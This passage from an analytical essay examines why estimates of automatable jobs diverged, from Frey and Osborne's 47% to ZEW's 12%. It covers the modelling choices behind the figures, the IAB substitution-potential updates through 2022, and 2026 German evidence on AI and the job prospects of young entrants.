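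Osborne and Frey also thought the low estimates were implausible on historical grounds. In 1900 more than 40% of the workforce was in agriculture, compared with less than 2% now, so an estimate of 47% did not seem extraordinary to them. However, that change took most of a century and was in actual employment, so it gives little guidance on how many jobs machines could take over within a decade or two.

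Ten days after Osborne and Frey's reply, the Mannheim group defended the lower figures in an essay that did not mention the reply, *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018). The essay repeated the fall from 38% to 9% and explained it by specialisation. It argued that workers in the same profession settle into different niches that are hard to automate, and that a job description based on a few representative workers misses these niches. This answers the doubt about variation within occupations, but the essay does not defend using sex, education or income as inputs. In *Digitalization and the future of work*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) still held that many estimates were "severely upward biased" because they ignored the hard-to-automate tasks in seemingly automatable occupations. ZEW also offers the American results by occupation for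 download with the 2017 article, which is the kind of data Osborne and Frey had requested from the OECD.

Later evidence supports the general idea that an occupation's tasks are not fixed. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) compares two rounds of PIAAC and attributes rising exposure to AI in high-income countries to changing tasks within occupations, not to people moving between occupations. The finding concerns change over time, so people in the same occupation could still do much the same work at any given moment.

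### Prediction and the 70 per cent threshold

Osborne and Frey directed their last main objection at the 2018 OECD paper alone. Both teams had trained their models on the Oxford labels, so one can compare how well each model predicts labels withheld from it. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen automatable case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-automatable one. Osborne and Frey wrote that their flexible model was substantively more accurate by this measure than the OECD's linear model. They took this as support for their own distribution of scores, in which most occupations lie near 0 or 100%.

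Even a high AUC does not show that a model puts the right share of occupations above the 70% high-risk threshold, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score moved two thirds of the way towards 50%, a score of 95% would become 65% and nobody would remain in the high-risk group, but the AUC would be the same.

The task-based method has the opposite problem, since its predictions tend towards the middle. Bonin and colleagues conceded that their data show no clear relationship between tasks and automation probability. They considered this a central finding, because it suggested that many people in supposedly endangered occupations do work that is hard to automate. But a survey with the wrong questions, or with questions that are too vague, would give the same result.

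An invented example shows how much this can matter. Half of all workers have a true score of 0.95 and the other half a true score of 0.05, so 50% are at high risk. The model does not know the scores and has to predict them from one task, which 70% of the high-scoring workers do and 30% of the low-scoring ones. Since the groups are equally large, 70% of the people who do the task belong to the high-scoring group. The best predictions are the averages:

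- with the task: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68
- without the task: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32

Nobody's predicted risk exceeds 0.70, so the high-risk share is zero. If the task separates the groups slightly better, with 80% of high-scoring and 20% of low-scoring workers doing it, the upper prediction rises to 0.77. Half of all workers do the task, so the high-risk share jumps to 50%, even though nobody's job has changed and the mean prediction is still 0.50.

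The share of workers with an automation probability above 70% depends on how well the survey questions distinguish between workers, as well as on how automatable their jobs are. The mean is less sensitive to how well the questions make that distinction. In the 2016 paper, the mean automation probability for Germany is 43% and the median 44%, which are less reassuring figures than the 12% of workers at high risk.

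The tendency towards the middle probably does not fully explain the low figures. In the example, this tendency does not change the mean, but the German mean of 43% is well below the 59% that Brzeski and Burk of ING-DiBa had calculated by occupation. Their data and coverage were different, so one cannot say how much of that gap comes from using tasks.

### A test with Austrian experts

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge examined how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Around the turn of 2018 they surveyed 35 experts, 21 specialists in machine learning and 14 from Austrian companies. For each of the most common occupations in Austria, the experts judged, yes or no, whether algorithms or mobile robots would replace its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. A yes did not mean the whole occupation would disappear. The Oxford experts had applied a stricter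 test, which required machines to be able to do every task.

Lorenz and colleagues turned the answers into two kinds of training data. For the binary model, they kept only the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed and labelled each 1 or 0. For the fractional model, they used the share of experts who said yes, so an occupation that split them evenly got 0.5. They matched both to German PIAAC respondents, whose occupations they knew in detail, and used the fitted models to score 2,051 Austrian workers.

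| Model | Training data | Tasks | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Occupations with at least 90% agreement | Each worker's own | 57% |
| Binary | At least 75% agreement | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Binary | At least 50% agreement | Each worker's own | 24% |
| Fractional | Share of experts who said yes | Median of the occupation | 20% |
| Fractional | Share of experts who said yes | Each worker's own | 12% |

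The most damaging result for the Mannheim group's explanation is the 45% high-risk share that Lorenz and colleagues found with a binary model. They used individual workers' tasks, along with sex and education, and their figure was still close to Frey and Osborne's 47%, so looking at individual jobs does not by itself produce a low figure. Within the fractional model, replacing the occupation's median tasks with each worker's own lowers the share by eight points, from 20% to 12%. Replacing the binary model with the fractional one lowers it by 33 points, from 45% to 12%.

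The 33 points reflect changes in the labels and samples as well as in the statistical model. The binary model used 868 observations of workers in occupations that the experts found easy to judge, while the fractional model used 1,658 observations and included the doubtful cases. Clear cases are easier to separate by their tasks, and better separation moves people across the 70% line, as in the invented example. This is why the binary results in the table range from 24% to 57%, depending on how much agreement Lorenz and colleagues required. Frey and Osborne also trained their model only on occupations whose labels they felt confident about, which probably contributed to their extreme scores.

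Yes-or-no labels do not always lead to a high share, however. Nedelkoska and Quintini trained their model on the Oxford labels and arrived at 14%. The share depends on the combination of labels, task questions and model, and the Austrian test varied only some of these.

The drop from 20% to 12% is easier to interpret because the expert judgements and the type of model stayed the same. It supports the Mannheim group's claim that task differences within occupations lower the estimate, though by much less than the 29 points in their 2017 article. Even this drop may overstate the effect, because using each occupation's median removes not only real differences between workers but also errors in their individual answers, which push predictions towards the middle.

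Lorenz and colleagues considered the lower shares more plausible because tasks vary within occupations, and because the fractional model preserves the experts' uncertainty and predicted better for workers it had not been trained on, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with slightly above 0.6 for the binary model. The argument about uncertainty is the strongest, because forcing a divided panel into yes or no discards information. The correlations are weaker evidence, since the two models predicted different things for different samples. A correlation, like the AUC, also stays the same when all predictions shrink proportionally toward the middle, so it cannot show which model puts the right number of workers above 70%.

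## How the estimates compare with events since 2015

Events since 2015 do not settle which of the estimated shares was right. Bonin and colleagues adopted Frey and Osborne's horizon of 10 to 20 years, which runs to about 2035, and their 12% estimate concerns what machines could do. Employment levels can neither confirm nor refute it, because employment could stay high if firms decided against machines that work well, and a recession could also cause mass unemployment.

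To test the estimates directly, engineers would have to review the jobs that people held around 2015 and judge whether machines can now do all of the work. Without such a review, one can still check whether machines have advanced where the Oxford experts expected, whether occupations with high scores have grown more slowly, and whether the people with the highest scores in 2015 are still the most exposed.

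### Technical potential since 2013

The IAB recalculates the substitution potential of occupations every three years, using the technology on the market at the time. The figures up to 2019 appear in the IAB's chart *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe*, and the institute has since added figures for 2022.

| Year | All insured employees | In occupations with a potential above 70% | Share |
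|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29.4 million | 4.4 million | 15% |
| 2016 | 31.6 million | 7.9 million | 25% |
| 2019 | 33.5 million | 11.3 million | 34% |
| 2022 | 34.4 million | 13.0 million | 38% |

The number of people in such occupations almost tripled in nine years. By 2022 the IAB's share, once similar to ZEW's 12%, was more than three times as large. This does not refute ZEW's estimate, because the two institutes measure different things.

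An occupation's automation potential can also change without new technology, because the Federal Employment Agency revises its lists of core tasks. The potential for cemetery workers fell from 60% to 44% between 2019 and 2022, after trimming hedges and clearing snow became core tasks. Cashiering and receiving goods are no longer core tasks for sales assistants in medical supply shops.

Dropping tasks in this way can hide automation that has already happened. Suppose an occupation has ten core tasks and machines could do eight of them, a potential of 80%. If firms automate five of the eight and the agency deletes those five from the list, machines could do three of the remaining five. The potential falls to 60%, and the occupation leaves the high group.

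In their update for 2016, published in 2018, Dengler and Matthes found that the potential had risen most in transport and logistics. It had fallen slightly in IT and scientific services because the content of those jobs had changed so much. The IAB attributed the rise from 2019 to 2022 mainly to new technology and much less to changed job profiles. About half of the 4,316 occupations listed in both 2019 and 2022 showed no change in potential.

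The share of employees above the 70% line grew by ten percentage points between 2013 and 2016, by nine between 2016 and 2019, and by only four between 2019 and 2022. Generative AI arrived in the last of these periods, but it mostly affected occupations that had started far below the line. A journalist's potential, for example, doubled from 20% to 40%, which is still too low to affect the share.

### The three bottlenecks after generative AI

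Frey and Osborne had expected three bottlenecks to hold up automation, and the first to ease was creative work. Between 2019 and 2022 the IAB's coders raised the automation potential of composers from 0% to 25% and that of radio and television presenters from 14% to 43%. The potential rose by about 30 percentage points for software developers and reached 100% for dubbing actors.

For example, the Oxford group labelled fashion designers 0, meaning not automatable, in 2013. By the IAB's count, machines could do 50% of a clothing designer's core tasks in 2019 and 88% in 2022. Under the strict Oxford rule the label would still have been 0 in 2022, but by a much narrower margin than in 2013. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, and the same coders would probably class more of this work as replaceable today.

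Bonin and colleagues suspected that the experts had overestimated what machines could do, but for creative work the experts now seem to have underestimated it. Their model also assigns a lower automation probability to workers who solve complex problems, an assumption that advances in AI have made doubtful.

By the IAB's measure, social intelligence has remained more of a barrier to automation. The automation potential of social and cultural occupations barely rose between 2019 and 2022, because most people in this group work in education, childcare and social work, where machines can fully take over only a few tasks.

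Perception and manipulation had a different problem from the start. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with the nine job ratings that represent the bottlenecks. As expected, occupations with high automation probabilities had lower creative and social ratings. But the manual ratings had no clear connection with the experts' labels among the 70 labelled occupations, and across all occupations, those with high automation probabilities required *more* manual dexterity.

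A likely reason is that manual jobs tend to demand little negotiation or originality, so the model scored them as automatable. If dexterity is hard for machines, the scores for many manual jobs were too high. Bonin and colleagues trained their own model on these scores, so their estimates may contain the same error. It could account for part of the 80% average probability of automation that they found for the least educated German workers.

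Coelli and Borland also criticised the labels themselves. The Oxford group had classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official task list for the occupation includes interviewing staff, supervising audits and advising managers. The experts had also assumed that the necessary data would be available, yet in 12 of the 13 analytical and professional occupations they labelled automatable, gathering information was of at least average importance to the job.

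Coelli and Borland's second criticism still holds, since somebody has to obtain the information that a machine works with. Their other argument about accountants is weaker now. They wrote in 2019 that interpretation was usually considered beyond the reach of AI, but language models now routinely interpret documents.

### High scores and job growth in the United States

Coelli and Borland then tested whether employment had grown more slowly in occupations with higher scores, as one would expect if technology affects employment and the scores rank occupations correctly. They did not test whether 47% of jobs had vanished, because they accepted that Frey and Osborne had not tried to predict the number of jobs.

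From 2013 to 2018, employment grew by 10.9% in American occupations below the high-risk line and by 7.4% in those above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The comparison covered 701 occupations and gave larger ones more weight. The link between automation risk and employment growth was clearer across the full range of scores. Employment in an occupation with an automation probability of 100% grew on average 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of zero.

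Most of that connection disappeared when Coelli and Borland accounted for the older distinction between routine and non-routine work, which Frey and Osborne had called inadequate. When they sorted occupations into four broad groups, the effect of the score fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Occupational group | Share of employment at high risk, 2013 | Employment growth, 2013–2018 |
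|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians | 12% | 12% |
| Office and sales workers | 81% | 1% |
| Production workers and machine operators | 61% | 11% |
| Food, cleaning, personal and protective services | 49% | 12% |

The scores seem consistent with employment trends for office and sales workers, most of whom had high-risk scores and whose employment hardly grew. They seem to fit poorly for production workers and machine operators, whose employment grew almost as fast as that of managers and professionals. Among service workers, personal care aides had a high-risk score, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

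Five years is a short period, and demand for care or factory goods can outweigh any effect of technology. But if the scores gave a rough timeline, as Frey and Osborne thought, a clearer difference should have appeared by 2018. The routine classification may also become less accurate from now on, because it treats professional work as safe and generative AI can do a good deal of that work.

The test does not apply directly to the 12% estimate, because Bonin and colleagues scored individual workers. Coelli and Borland were sceptical of this approach too. They attributed the Mannheim group's 9% estimate for the United States mainly to the broad occupational groups in the PIAAC data, and little of it to variation among people in the same job.

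The IAB found a pattern in Germany similar to the American one. On average, employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher substitution potential. The institute left open whether this would continue after 2022.

### German employment and AI

The number of insured employees in Germany rose by 5 million, or 17%, between the end of 2013 and the end of 2022. Over the same period, the number working in occupations with a high substitution potential rose by 8.6 million. Many things besides automation affect total employment, and nobody knows how it would have changed without new machines. But the figures rule out the newspapers' preferred interpretation of the 2015 estimates, that a large technical potential for automation soon means fewer jobs.

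Slow adoption is part of the explanation. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), the Halle economic research institute IWH cites a 2025 survey of German firms in which 24% used generative AI, another 9% planned to, and 67% had no plans to. Larger firms are more likely to use it, so more than 24% of employees probably work at firms that do.

In October 2026 the IAB compared full-time employment since 2022 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI (*KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen*, "AI not a job killer so far, but career starters increasingly affected"). It found no general decline in the highly exposed occupations. Among people aged 30 to 39, employment grew almost 6 percentage points more in those occupations than in the others, and among people aged 40 to 64 it grew about 5 points more.

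People in their twenties were the exception. Their full-time employment fell by 3.8% in highly exposed occupations and by 2.6% in less exposed ones, according to *KI und Berufseinstieg* in the trade magazine manage it. The gap is small, and the link between exposure and falling employment is not statistically significant for this age group, though it has been getting stronger. The IAB gave more weight to the weak economy. In occupations concentrated in struggling sectors, employment in this age group fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025.

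Four weeks later, the Munich-based ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) ("Early indicator shows strong effect of AI on newcomers' job prospects") presented an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. In occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of young people starting their careers is falling, while overall employment remains stable. ifo president Clemens Fuest saw no broad job losses from AI so far.

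The two institutes therefore agree on the direction and the age group, and differ mainly in how much they attribute to AI. A fall in exposed occupations does not by itself identify the cause, since firms in a downturn may stop hiring beginners in the same occupations for other reasons. Because the IAB made a comparison with the business cycle, its more cautious conclusion is better supported for the years up to 2025.

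Few employers that have stopped hiring beginners give AI as a reason, either. The ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with the job platform Stepstone, in which 29% of German HR managers said they were currently hiring no career starters. Of these, 4% gave AI and automation as a reason, or about 1% of all the managers surveyed. But the survey counts managers rather than jobs, so a few large employers could account for many of the missing jobs. HR managers may also not know that a department has asked for fewer beginners because its experienced staff now get more done with AI.

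### Who is exposed

The IAB's updates offer a partial check on the ZEW report's finding that the least educated were the most exposed. The table gives average substitution potential by job requirements.

| Usual requirement of the job | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vocational training | 46% | 59% | 57% |
| At least two years of vocational training | 45% | 58% | 62% |
| Master craftsman's certificate or bachelor's degree | 33% | 45% | 50% |
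| At least four years of higher education | 19% | 26% | 36% |

The small fall for unskilled jobs between 2019 and 2022 comes from a revised classification of occupations, and the IAB considers their potential roughly unchanged. In the same period, the potential rose by almost 10 points in the jobs with the highest requirements, more than in any other group. In 2024 the IAB stressed that digitalisation was now affecting highly qualified people more.

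Jobs that require a long university education have become more exposed, but they still have the lowest potential by a wide margin. In the table, the gap between them and jobs that require vocational training widened from 26 points in 2013 to 32 in 2019, and generative AI brought it back to 26 in 2022.

In the IAB study of October 2026, which considers only exposure to AI, the ranking does reverse, and academic occupations are on average more exposed than non-academic ones. The substitution potential covers every kind of computer-controlled machine, including the robots and production systems that have long been able to do factory work. The education gradient of 2015 therefore still roughly describes automation in general, at least at the upper end, but it describes exposure to AI poorly.

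Higher exposure to AI has not so far meant worse prospects. The IAB found its clearest warning signs among people in their twenties in non-academic occupations and in manufacturing, despite the public debate about graduates who cannot find a first job. In both areas, higher exposure goes with falling employment. Manufacturing has many other problems, so the pattern could have causes besides AI. Melanie Arntz, who wrote the 2016 OECD paper with Gregory and Zierahn and is now vice-director of the IAB, wants researchers to keep monitoring AI as one possible influence beyond 2025.
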